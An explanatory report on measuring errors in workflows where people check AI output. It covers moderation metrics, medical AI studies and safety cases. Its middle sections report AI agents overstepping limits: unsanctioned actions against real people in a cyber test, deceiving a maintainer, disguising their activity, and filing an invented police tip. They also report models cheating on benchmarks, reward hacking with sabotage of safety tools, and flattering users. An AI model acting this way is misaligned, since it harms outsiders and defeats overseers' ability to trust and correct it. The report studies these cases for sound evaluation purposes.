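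Some posts are hard for both people and models to judge. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) gave 1,854 American adults and six reasoning models pairs of posts and asked which was more likely to break a policy resembling X's. It compared how long people took with how much text the models generated while reasoning, and found that people and models responded similarly to difficulty. Human labels may therefore be least reliable on difficult posts, where evaluators need them most.

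Meta also trains its models on reviewers' decisions, so if reviewers habitually misread a dialect, a model can learn the same mistake. As precautions, Meta runs a silent trial of a new system on current posts before launch, has people assess the results, and audits random samples of decisions by both algorithms and reviewers.

### What appeals leave out

A successful appeal is good evidence of a mistake, but many mistakes never lead to one. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, 1,000 of them wrongly. If 200 of the wronged users appeal and 150 win, the platform restores 1.5% of the posts it removed, although 10% of the removals were wrong. Making appeals harder would lower the share of posts restored without improving the model.

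Facebook's figures for the first half of 2025 show how much appeals vary by rule. The last column is approximate because some restorations followed complaints from an earlier period.

| Reason for removal | Automated share of removals | Complaints per 100 removals | Restorations per 100 complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 99% | 4 | 27 |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 94% | 14 | 55 |
| Hateful conduct | 49% | 21 | 12 |
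| Bullying and harassment | 15% | 23 | 17 |
| All ordinary posts | 81% | 9 | 35 |

Spam removals may attract few complaints because the filter is accurate, or because spammers open another account instead. Facebook reversed more than half of the nudity removals that users complained about. But people who know they broke the rule have less reason to complain, so the uncontested removals were probably right more often.

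Posters' appeals also can't reveal violations that stayed up, because posters have no reason to appeal when their posts are left up. Complaints from the people who reported those posts can. They made 1.94 million complaints about Facebook's decisions on ordinary posts, and Facebook removed something in about 10% of cases. These complaints still leave out violations that nobody reported.

A figure from outside the platforms is biased the other way, toward overstating their mistakes. TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe's First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes* reports that an independent dispute-settlement body overturned the platforms' decisions in more than three-quarters of its rulings between November 2024 and August 2025. Users choose which disputes to bring, and the body sometimes ruled in their favour because the platform had not sent it the content.

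### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Platforms with at least 45 million EU users must report every six months and break the indicators down by official EU language.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets out a common template in which platforms must report the accuracy, precision and recall of their automated systems for content removed automatically. Platforms must describe how they calculated these figures, but the instructions don't prescribe a method or specify who decides the right answer. Reporting human reviewers' accuracy is optional, so a platform can comply without showing whether its reviewers make the results better or worse.

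Platforms also use the template to report how many measures they took solely by automated means and how many they took without any automation. A removal that a model proposes and a person approves, like all 6,000 in the example, fits neither category.

### Three platforms' figures

Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared the first reports to use the template, which cover July to December 2025. These are three of the platforms' own figures for automated moderation:

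| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| YouTube (users' content) | 98.92% | 86.35% | 0.15% |

TikTok seems to find nearly all violations, Facebook half and YouTube almost none. But the figures themselves suggest that the platforms measured different things.

If TikTok's three figures describe one set of cases, about 964 of every 1,000 cases must have been violations. The system would catch 904 of them, miss 60 and wrongly flag 22 of the other 36 cases, and those 82 errors give the reported accuracy of 91.8%. A random sample of uploads is very unlikely to contain so many violations. Social Media Today also gives 93.8% as the share of violating content that TikTok's automation acted on without human review. If TikTok calculated recall that way, the calculation leaves out violations that neither software nor people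 found. By the same method, the model in the example would have a recall of 100%, because it had flagged everything that reviewers removed.

The same reasoning implies that only about 1% of YouTube's cases were violations. In a million cases, the system would catch about 16 of 10,800 violations, and it could have reached the same 98.92% accuracy by doing nothing. YouTube may depend that heavily on people and user reports, or Google may have counted a video as a miss if software flagged it and a person then removed it. The model in the example would have a recall of zero under that definition, since reviewers made every removal. YouTube separately reported a recall of 99.96% for adverts.

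The platforms also differ in what they treat as an error. For the first half of 2025, Meta used the *automation overturn rate*, the share of automated actions that it later reversed. The rate was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together. For ordinary posts on Facebook, it ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, so every language was above the overall figure. The overall figure probably includes closed accounts. Facebook's automation closed 105 million accounts, and the platform restored fewer than 1% of all the accounts it closed. Meta acknowledges that not every restored post had been removed in error, and that it does not restore every post that was.

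Facebook's later precision figure of 96% is close to 100% minus that 4.1%. This may be a coincidence, but an evaluator should ask whether the figure was based on restorations, because it would then undercount errors in the same way.

TikTok counts an automated decision as right if it was "confirmed as correct", according to a statement quoted in Social Media Today. The value of this measure depends on who did the confirming and whether they could see the system's decision.

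Platforms do not consistently separate automated decisions from human ones. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires them to record each restriction they impose in a public database. Trujillo and colleagues found that TikTok marked 91% of its entries as fully automated. Facebook marked none, even though its transparency report described extensive automation. YouTube's transparency report also showed far more automation than its database entries did.

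Meta also publishes a broader measure, *enforcement precision*, which its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* define as the share of all removals that were correct. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, it averaged about 91% on Facebook worldwide at the end of the first half of 2026. This figure combines automated and human decisions, so it describes the workflow's removals. It and the 96% cover different periods and regions, so the difference between them doesn't show that people made things worse.

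### Experiments with AI assistance

There is less experimental evidence for content moderation than for medicine or coding. None of the studies below showed professional moderators a platform's own flags and compared the moderators' decisions with those of the model alone.

The largest body of data comes from Community Notes, the system in which X's users add context to misleading posts and other users rate it. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) analysed 19,146 notes that an AI drafted and people helped refine. The notes improved with feedback, and factual corrections were among the suggestions most likely to be included. Yet fewer of these joint notes earned the "helpful" rating needed for display than of those written by people alone or AI alone.

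The joint notes appeared to do worse, but the comparison is not a fair test of whether human involvement was again the cause. These notes mostly dealt with posts that had attracted no other notes, and few people helped refine them. A fair test would have the AI write notes for the same posts with and without human feedback.

In *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments* (2025), people wrote notes and then revised them after receiving supportive, neutral or argumentative feedback from an AI. In a second experiment, 1,354 people rated the original and revised notes, and the researchers concluded that AI feedback can improve them. Because the AI was commenting on people's work, the result provides little evidence of how well people catch an AI's mistakes.

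Supervision may affect how well reviewers use a model. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) gave workers recommendations from an AI that was right 85% of the time, better than any of them alone. Every worker improved with its help. But making their reliance on the AI visible reduced by a quarter the number who beat 85%. If moderators react similarly, monitoring how often they agree with the model could make them reject good advice.

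In *ComplLLM* (2026), participants judged whether the last reply in each of 28 conversations was toxic, sometimes unaided, sometimes with an AI's verdict, and sometimes with a list of relevant features but no verdict. A platform could run the same comparison with its own reviewers, using posts that independent experts had already labelled.

### Replacing reviewers with AI

Large platforms are already reducing human review. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that AI does half of Meta's content review. The 90% refers to the review workload for specific content formats, not to staff, according to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026). The newsletter Shopifreaks (2026) reports that Meta cut its moderators for the EU from about 7,700 in March to 5,900. TikTok had 3,738 in the first half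 of 2026, down from 6,354 in October 2024, according to Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026).

Meta says that in recent tests its new AI moderation systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations (Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Employees told the *Guardian* that the systems often misunderstand nuance, especially in languages other than English, and that users now find it harder to get mistakes fixed.

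Both accounts could be true. Results could be worse in some languages despite an average improvement of 13%, and a test of first decisions would not measure the effect of losing people who used to repair unusual mistakes. Because Meta compared AI and people working separately, its results don't show how either compares with a workflow in which people check the AI's flags. That workflow might do better than both or, as in several of the diagnostic studies, worse than the AI alone.

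According to Meta's public figures, about one removal in ten was wrong in the third quarter of 2025, and the rate was similar in mid-2026. But the error rate can hold steady because a platform has stopped acting on difficult cases. The Danish publication *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* cites an analysis that found a 74% cut in moderation on Instagram in the EU during 2025, after Meta changed its policies.

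User reports are also inconclusive. Shopifreaks notes that reports of terrorist content on Instagram rose by almost 38% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, and reports of child sexual exploitation rose by about 22%. On Facebook, every major category of report fell by more than 10%, even though the same company was making the same change there.

*Prevalence* would be better evidence because it includes violations that the model missed. It is an estimate, from random samples, of how much of what users see breaks the rules. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* say that prevalence stayed broadly consistent in the first half of 2026, but also that the company is starting to use AI to help measure it. If the measuring model misses the same violations as the model that removes posts, neither count will include them. Even a platform with no human reviewers would need people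 to label part of the random sample.

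## When caught errors hide misaligned behaviour

Suppose an AI scribe drafts a note that records normal findings from an abdominal examination that the doctor never performed. The doctor notices and deletes the sentence. The scribe may have misheard something, which would be a mistake. Or its training may have favoured complete-looking notes because doctors approved them more often, so that it now fills gaps with invented findings. That would be misalignment, since neither the developer nor the doctor wanted this behaviour. Either way, the signed note is correct and the patient comes to no harm, so the two cases look identical in outcome statistics.

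A mistake is a failed attempt at the intended task, but a misaligned output may succeed at a different one, such as getting a note signed. A more capable model would mishear less often, but if its training still favoured complete-looking notes, it might invent more convincing findings.

This difference affects how many errors operators will catch. Misheard words aren't selected to escape notice, so some look absurd and others plausible. But if training has rewarded whatever operators approve, the wrong outputs that remain will tend to be ones operators don't recognise as wrong. A catch rate measured on ordinary mistakes could greatly overestimate how many of these errors operators will catch.

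It is often hard to tell which kind of error has occurred. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* argues that behaviour alone will become a poorer guide as models grow more capable, because any suspicious action will have more plausible explanations. *Why did my model do that* calls for methods that can exonerate a model as well as incriminate it. Sometimes the fault lies in the request. In its summer 2026 simulations, Anthropic distinguishes *harmful compliance*, where a user asks for something harmful, from *agentic misalignment*, where the model pursues a motivation of its own.

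An evaluator can record what a model did without first determining its motive. NIST, the US standards agency, takes this approach to models that cheat in tests. It argues that the validity of a measurement depends on whether a solution violated the evaluator's intent, regardless of the model's intent.

### Two attempts with no known harm

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the models' full capabilities. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 actions outside the scope of the test, directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an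 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainers, one of whom refused the code.

That maintainer had no part in the test. AISI discovered the behaviour because its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems, through general monitoring not designed to watch the agents. The team contained the incident within about an hour, and AISI's investigation has found no resulting real-world harm. But AISI says harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases, because avoiding it depended on people's vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

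It is unclear how much of this was misalignment. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules, but the same behaviour also occurred in runs with adequate instructions. AISI cannot yet say when the agent understood that its actions were real. If it wrongly took everything around it for a simulation, it was mistaken about its surroundings, but its attempts to deceive people would still be worrying.

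Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this incident and three earlier ones to failures of operational security in its testing and to two alignment problems in its models. Anthropic elsewhere calls these problems biased reasoning and recklessness. Recklessness is hard to classify because it falls between intended harm and an honest mistake. A driver who speeds through a red light doesn't intend a crash, but few people would call the crash an honest mistake. Recklessness counts as misalignment here because nobody intended the model to take such risks.

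A less serious incident, a model's submission of a sensitive form, is one of several unintended actions listed in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the details. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page concerned an unsolved homicide and had a police form for tips. The model submitted a message claiming to recall someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Its instructions prohibited destructive submissions but not forms in general. This gap may explain why the model submitted the form, but not why it posed as a possible witness.

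*Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the police did not act on the tip because their system had automatically marked it as spam. *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (Novaknown, 2026) adds that the tip did enter police records and that only the notification email went to spam. In either case, the filter hid the tip from detectives and from anyone else who might have raised the alarm. Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs 72 days later.

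An evaluation that recorded only outcomes would have missed nearly everything of interest in both incidents:

| | What an outcome-only evaluation would record | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's test | Whether each run solved the challenge, and no known harm | 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs |
| The police tip | An example task completed, and no investigation misdirected | An invented statement sent to the police, unnoticed for 72 days |

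In the second case, the model's score might even have gone up, because submitting the form completed a task.

The numbers from AISI's test are just as misleading if they cover only harm. By the rule of three, 122 runs without harm would put the rate of harmful runs below about 2.5%. But agents attempted something unsanctioned in 8% of runs, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 did so in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. None of these percentages is a good estimate for ordinary use, because the test was missing filters. The runs weren't independent either, because one agent left material online that later agents found and reused.

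### When approval becomes a training signal

Developers commonly train models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training adjusts the first model to score higher on those predictions. This works well when people can recognise a good answer, but otherwise it rewards answers that merely look good.

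Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers 1,000 hard questions. Reviewers approve all of its correct answers, and they catch 90% of obvious errors and 30% of plausible ones. Training then raises the approval rate without teaching the model to answer any more of the questions:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 600 | 600 |
| Obvious errors | 300 | 100 |
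| Plausible errors | 100 | 300 |
| Answers that reviewers approve | 700 | 820 |
| Errors that reviewers catch | 300 of 400 (75%) | 180 of 400 (45%) |

The model's error rate is still 40%, but 220 errors get past the reviewers instead of 100, even though the reviewers are as good as ever at catching each kind of error. Approval therefore rises from 70% to 82%, and a developer who saw that rise would think the model had improved. This can happen without the model planning to deceive anyone, because training reinforces whatever earns approval.

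In practice, training usually produces more correct answers too. The danger is greatest on tasks where the model can't find the right answer, or where checking an answer would take a reviewer much longer than the job allows.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They then gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether an answer was correct, and compared the judgements with the known right answers. RLHF made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and by 18.3 points on the programs. If operators corrected every error they noticed, their catch rate would fall by the same amounts.

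The models were small even for 2024, and people with more time might have caught more errors. The experiment therefore shows that approval can have this effect, but not how large the effect is in a current deployment.

Later research has found related behaviour when a program approves a model's output. According to NIST, researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic built "impossible" versions of common benchmarks, on which a model can succeed only by cheating. Some leading models cheated in a majority of cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often. A workflow that accepted their results because the tests passed would have recorded the cheating as success.

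Training on such checks can also affect how a model behaves elsewhere. In November 2025, Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study of an experimental model trained on real coding environments used in Claude's development. The researchers gave the model information about ways to cheat, and it learned to use them. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that it also began to hide its intentions and sabotage safety tools, which nobody had trained it to do. The researchers then used ordinary chat prompts to apply RLHF, which rewards behaviour that people approve of. After that, the model behaved well in chat-like tests but remained misaligned in agentic tasks.

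### The GPT-4o update

A developer can also discount people's doubts because its approval figures look good. OpenAI described such a case in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). On 25 April 2025, it released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, too eager to please. The updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

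OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, automated evaluations looked good, and a small user trial suggested that people liked the new version. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have confirmed this. It released the update because of the positive user signals, began to withdraw it three days later, and called the release the wrong decision.

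The testers had partly noticed the problem, but this does not count as catching it, because nobody corrected it before release. Users were poorly placed to catch it, since someone who wants to hear that an impulsive plan is brilliant is unlikely to give that answer a thumbs-down.

The same thing could happen more slowly in any workflow where the vendor trains the model on its customers' acceptances and edits. An evaluator should ask whether the vendor does this. If it does, errors seeded from an old version's mistakes may be easier to catch than the new version's own errors, and the evaluator should measure the catch rate again with each release.

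### Safe answers by unsafe routes

A good outcome can conceal bad decisions within a single case, even when the model makes honest mistakes. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replayed 300 medical cases in stages. They drew 96 from a Chinese cardiology department, 96 from an American hospital database and 108 from a public set of teaching cases. At each stage, an AI system received only the evidence available by then and recommended tests, treatments and whether to discharge the patient. Physicians and other clinically trained raters assessed the potential harm of each decision in a sample of the replays. The results did not affect any real patient's care.

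Among replays of the Chinese cases in which a system reached an acceptable final diagnosis, 55.2% included at least one decision with moderate or severe potential harm. The figure was 76.2% for the American cases and 39.6% for the teaching cases. The most common failure in the Chinese cases was omitting something urgent. A patient with a heart attack might get the right diagnosis at discharge but go without a necessary drug on the first day.

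Scoring only the final diagnosis misses potentially harmful decisions made along the way. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest general model, reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of the Chinese replays, but 35.2% of those replays included a potentially harmful decision. In 1,000 such admissions, it would reach an acceptable diagnosis in about 916, but would do so without a potentially harmful decision in only about 594.

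Chen and colleagues then tested what happens after somebody corrects the system. They took 150 replays up to the first error and continued each one with different kinds of feedback. In one version, they told the system only that its decision had been rejected and that it should reconsider. In another, they explained the problem, gave the right action and said why.

| | Rejection only | Correction with an explanation |
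|---|---|---|
| Original error resolved by the next stage | 24.8% | 73.6% |
| New, unrelated and potentially harmful problem within two stages | 19.7% | 30.2% |

Explaining the error was clearly more effective than rejecting the decision, but the case often remained unsafe. The system resolved about 74 of every 100 errors that were corrected with an explanation. In 21 of those 74, a new potentially harmful problem followed, and in about 13 others the next decision was still not medically defensible. That left about 40 safe recoveries, but an evaluator who checked only whether the error was repaired would report a catch rate of 74%.

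It is less clear that the explanations caused the extra problems. The 10.5-point gap between the two kinds of feedback has a confidence interval of 1.9 to 19.1 points, so the true difference could be small. Few of the corrections contained a new risk. Chen and colleagues suggest that systems sometimes kept using a correction after new test results had made it out of date. Consistent with this, claims unsupported by the latest evidence made up 21% of the new problems after explained corrections and 13% after bare rejections.

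Judgements of potential harm also vary a lot. When ten raters assessed the same 50 errors, their agreement on whether the harm was at least moderate was only slightly better than chance (a kappa of 0.16). Replacing the raters with a model would not solve this, because the AI judge in the study classified 50% of decisions as potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% for the human raters. A hospital repeating the exercise would need its own clinicians to agree on what counts as harm before it compared systems.

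### Is a stopped attempt the workflow doing its job?

Many people would say that evaluating the combined workflow is enough. A bank expects attempted fraud and judges its controls by how much money it loses. An organisation that employs reviewers likewise expects the model to produce some bad output, and if the reviewers stop all of it, nobody is worse off. AISI credits human review and good security practice with limiting the damage in its test.

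This argument is sound when the barrier is reliable and is part of the workflow. Suppose a company lets an agent make payments of up to £100, and its bank rejects larger payments unless a manager approves them. If the agent tries to pay £10,000 without approval, the bank will block the payment however persuasive the agent's explanation is. The payment workflow has worked, but the attempt is still a reason for concern about the model, especially if the company also uses it somewhere without a limit.

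Neither 2026 incident meets that standard. AISI did not employ the maintainer who refused the malicious code, and could not have ensured that the next project's maintainer would be as careful. The spam filter was meant to sort messages, and nobody had shown that it could recognise false witness statements. Philadelphia's police have procedures for vetting tips, which might have exposed this one if it had reached a detective, but nobody had tested them on it.

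The argument also assumes that the attempts people know about are the only ones. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. In August 2026, it examined a set of transcripts that the search had missed and found a fourth incident, from January. A deliberate search can miss cases, and most organisations have never done one.

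A misaligned agent may also try again after it is caught, whereas a scribe that mishears a word does not look for another way to get it into the note once corrected. In AISI's test, when someone publicly challenged the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. If a reviewer stops 95% of attempts and an agent makes 20 independent ones, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64%. The agent may do better still if it learns from each refusal, while a reviewer who has become suspicious may stop more attempts. A catch rate measured on single, unrelated mistakes does not account for either effect.

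### What to record

The record should first describe the attempted action as it was before anyone intervened. For example, an entry should read "Agent submitted an invented witness statement" rather than "form issue resolved". The organisation should also keep the original output and the log of the agent's steps. If the motive is unclear, the organisation can note that in the entry and leave the question for a later investigation.

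The next entry should record who or what stopped the attempt, and at which stage. It should distinguish the organisation's reviewers from customers and outsiders, and people from software. It should also record what the agent did next, because a refusal is weaker evidence of control if the agent then tries again.

Finally, the organisation should record whether a designed barrier or luck stopped the attempt. It can reasonably call a barrier designed if someone put it there to stop this kind of action, has tested it, and can make sure it will still be there next month. By this standard, AISI was lucky that the maintainer refused, even though reviewing outsiders' code was part of the maintainer's job.

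Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company finds 40 attempts at unsanctioned actions in 10,000 agent runs, and none did any harm. The company's approval steps and access limits stopped 30, outsiders refused seven, and three failed because a website happened to be down. A record of outcomes alone would omit that the company's controls stopped 75% of the known attempts, and that the other ten, about one run in 1,000, were harmless only by luck. In a safety case, all 40 attempts would be evidence about the model, but only the 30 that the company stopped would support the claim that its controls work.

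## Choosing what a safety case certifies

Suppose a hospital wants an AI model to draft letters to patients after clinic visits, with a clinician checking each letter before it goes out. Whoever writes the safety case has to decide whether the system is the model alone or also includes the clinicians. If it is the model alone, the argument must rest on the quality of the drafts. If it includes the clinicians, the argument can also rest on their catching errors, but then it needs evidence that they do.

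### Drawing the boundary

The *system boundary* separates what a safety case covers, and must support with evidence, from what it assumes. Somebody has to keep checking that the assumptions still hold. They make up much of what *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) calls the system's "operational context". For example, the maintainer who refused an agent's malicious code in the UK AI Security Institute's test was outside any boundary that the institute could have drawn.

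Inside the boundary, the author starts with one main claim and breaks it into narrower ones until evidence can support each of them. Engineers often draw the result as a chart in *goal structuring notation*, which *Safety Cases* (2024) also uses for advanced AI. For the hospital's letters, the chart might contain the following:

| Part of the argument | Content |
|---|---|
| Main claim | At most 1% of letters sent contain a clinically significant error |
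| Context | Version 3 of the model, adult outpatients, no more than 40 letters per clinician per day |
| Claim about the model | At most 5% of drafts contain such an error |
| Evidence for it | Experts score a random sample of unedited drafts |
| Claim about the clinicians | They correct at least 80% of the faulty drafts |
| Evidence for it | A test with seeded errors |
| Assumption | Clinicians add no errors of their own |

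The chart also has to give the reasoning that connects the claims, which here is the formula for the workflow error rate (5% × 20% = 1%). A critic can then dispute a specific piece of evidence or step in the reasoning. The last row looks especially doubtful, since clinicians in several of the studies above overruled a model that was right.

Even a safety case that is mostly about a model needs some claim about how the model will be used. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) uses four claims to argue that an AI agent trained through debate is safe. Three are about the agent: it has become good at the debate game, good play implies that it is mostly honest, and it will not become significantly less honest during deployment. The fourth is that the deployment context tolerates some errors. An agent could satisfy the first three and still be unsafe in a job where a single dishonest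 answer would be disastrous.

### The argument for certifying the workflow

On this view, a safety case should certify how a draft is used, because a draft does no harm until someone uses it. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues more generally in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety is a property of a whole system, not of its separate parts. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Neither its legs nor its software had broken, but the legs probably gave a false touchdown signal as they unfolded, which caused the software to shut down the engines too early.

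The hospital's letters could go wrong in the same way. The model might leave a dose blank when a recording is unclear, and a clinician might read the blank as "no medication". Testing the model alone would not reveal this error, because leaving the dose blank is sensible, and neither would testing the clinician without the model.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that most questions about AI safety have no answer until someone specifies a context. Their main example is a phishing email, which may look like any other urgent request to click on a link. The malicious part is the web page, which the model never sees. A model that refused to write such emails would have to refuse ordinary ones too, so Narayanan and Kapoor want most defences to be outside the model, for example in email scanners.

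However, that essay is mainly about misuse. It sets aside the harms of people relying too much on flawed legal or medical advice, and grants that studying models makes sense for understanding those harms. An operator who misses a model's error is much closer to overreliance than to phishing, so the essay supports certifying only the workflow less strongly than its title suggests.

In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues say they think tests of AI alone steer developers towards replacing people, so they want evaluators to measure how well people and AI perform together. Their argument is about the direction of AI development rather than certification, and they would keep tests of models alone for basic screening. But they think assessments critical to deployment need real participants.

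In the experiment with the British public, for example, certifying the chatbots on how well they did alone would have meant approving a service whose users named relevant conditions less often than people relying on their usual methods.

Certifying the workflow also takes little work. By the rule of three, 300 finished letters without a significant error would show with 95% confidence that the workflow error rate is below about 1%. Nobody would have to score raw drafts or seed errors.

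### The argument for certifying the model

A developer may sell one model to thousands of organisations. Suppose its error rate is 5% everywhere and operators add no errors. A customer whose operators catch 95% of errors will have 0.25% of results wrong, one whose operators catch 80% will have 1%, and one without review will have 5%. A certificate based on the first customer's results would understate the third's error rate by a factor of 20, whereas an accurate error rate for the model alone would be useful to all three.

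The developer can also obtain that figure more easily. A clinic that sends 50 letters a month would take a year to collect 600 drafts, and the developer might have released several versions by then. Rare behaviour is even harder for a small customer to measure. If an agent attempts something unsanctioned once in 10,000 runs, a customer with 500 runs will probably not see it.

Human reviewers are less permanent than a safety case may suggest. They change jobs, their queues grow, and a good record may persuade a manager that they are unnecessary. Relying on them is riskier when the model has shown misaligned behaviour, because a model that tries to get around its instructions may do so again in a workflow that nobody monitors.

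*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at that of the system or its deployment, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful.

A model-only certificate has limits too. A model's error rate depends on the cases it gets, as the silent trial of the kidney model showed, so "5% everywhere" was a generous assumption. The certificate also cannot rule out errors that operators introduce, which can spoil even a perfect model's output.

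### Separate claims about each part

*Safety Cases* suggests dividing a large system into subsystems. A developer first asks how each subsystem could cause an unacceptable outcome by itself, then how several could cause one together. The paper's example of a subsystem is an AI agent combined with a classifier that monitors the agent's outputs. The equivalent for the hospital is to make separate claims about the drafts, the clinicians' checking and the finished letters.

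Four common changes show how the options differ. The table assumes the limits in the hospital's chart.

| Change | Only the workflow has a certificate | Only the model has one | Separate claims cover both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gets an upgrade | The hospital must test the workflow again | The developer must test the model again | Both the model and the catch rate need new tests, since the new version may make different errors |
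| The workload doubles | The certificate lapses, and nobody knows how much worse the letters could get | The certificate is still valid, but never covered the finished letters | The claim about clinicians lapses, but at most 5% of letters would contain a model error even if they caught none |
| A second hospital buys the model | It has to start from nothing | It can use the certificate if its cases are similar | It can reuse the claim about the model if its cases are similar, but must test its own clinicians |
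| The hospital ends review | The certificate lapses and puts no useful limit on the model's errors | The certificate now covers the finished letters | The 5% limit remains |

The model-only certificate remains valid after more of these changes, but it does not help the hospital decide whether to start using the system. A model with a 5% error rate fails the hospital's 1% standard, even though the workflow might meet it. The workflow-only certificate does help with that decision, but it becomes nearly useless when something changes. Making separate claims about the model and the workflow serves both purposes but requires more testing.

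Separate claims about the model and the clinicians also produce a looser limit on the final error rate. Combining a pessimistic figure for each assumes bad luck in both samples, which is unlikely. The hospital should therefore test a sample of finished letters as well. If that sample contains many more errors than the separate claims allow, at least one of those claims must be wrong.

The cheaper test of finished letters would be enough if the workflow never changed, but few workflows stay the same for long, because developers replace models often and customers may have no say in when. Where clinicians' corrections keep the error rate down, it seems reasonable to require separate claims about the model and the operators. The developer can supply much of the evidence about the model, so each customer would mainly need to measure its own operators and check that its cases are similar to those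 the developer tested.

### Medical devices and cars

The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on software that marks suspicious areas on scans, first issued in 2012, already separates two of these tests. In a *standalone test*, the developer compares the software's marks with the right answers, with no clinician involved. In a *reader study*, clinicians read the same scans with and without the software.

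The standalone test corresponds to the model error rate, e, and the reader study shows whether clinicians do better with the software's help. Neither result by itself is a catch rate. A developer could calculate one from a reader study by looking at the scans the software got wrong. But an overall comparison of clinicians with and without help can hide a poor result on those scans, as Shi and colleagues' committees showed.

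Car makers go further and consider people's ability to avoid harm when deciding how carefully they must build a component. Under the standard ISO 26262, engineers rate each possible fault for the severity of the injuries it could cause, how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous, and its *controllability*, which is how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm.

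When a fault could kill someone in a situation that arises on most journeys, the component's required safety level depends on how many drivers could avoid the harm. It must meet level D, the most demanding, if fewer than 90% could, level C if between 90% and 99% could, and level B if more than 99% could. An engineer who overestimates drivers will therefore under-engineer the car, much as a hospital that overestimates its clinicians may accept a poor model.

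The evidence about drivers can be thin. The 2018 edition accepts a test in which all 20 drivers cope as support for the middle rating. That result shows with 95% confidence that at least about 85% of drivers would cope, which is short of 90%. Showing 90% would take 29 successes out of 29, and showing 99% would take 299 out of 299.

The comparison with AI review is imperfect, partly because a driver can feel a car pull to the left, whereas a clinician may have no sign that a dose is wrong. The type of error also differs. ISO 26262 addresses faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems, while a separate standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise without a fault, such as when a perception system works as designed but misjudges a cyclist. Most errors in AI drafts are of this second kind.

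### European and British rules

The EU's AI Act divides duties among the developers of general-purpose models, the *providers* who supply high-risk AI systems and the *deployers* who use them. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* explains that the model developers' obligations began to apply on 2 August 2025. *Article 55* requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. These duties apply to the model regardless of what its customers do with it.

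The European Commission's *Article 14* will require providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must enable those people to understand a system's limits, override its output, stop it and remain aware of automation bias. *Article 15* will require providers to declare the system's accuracy in its instructions and to make it perform consistently throughout its life. *Article 26* will require deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

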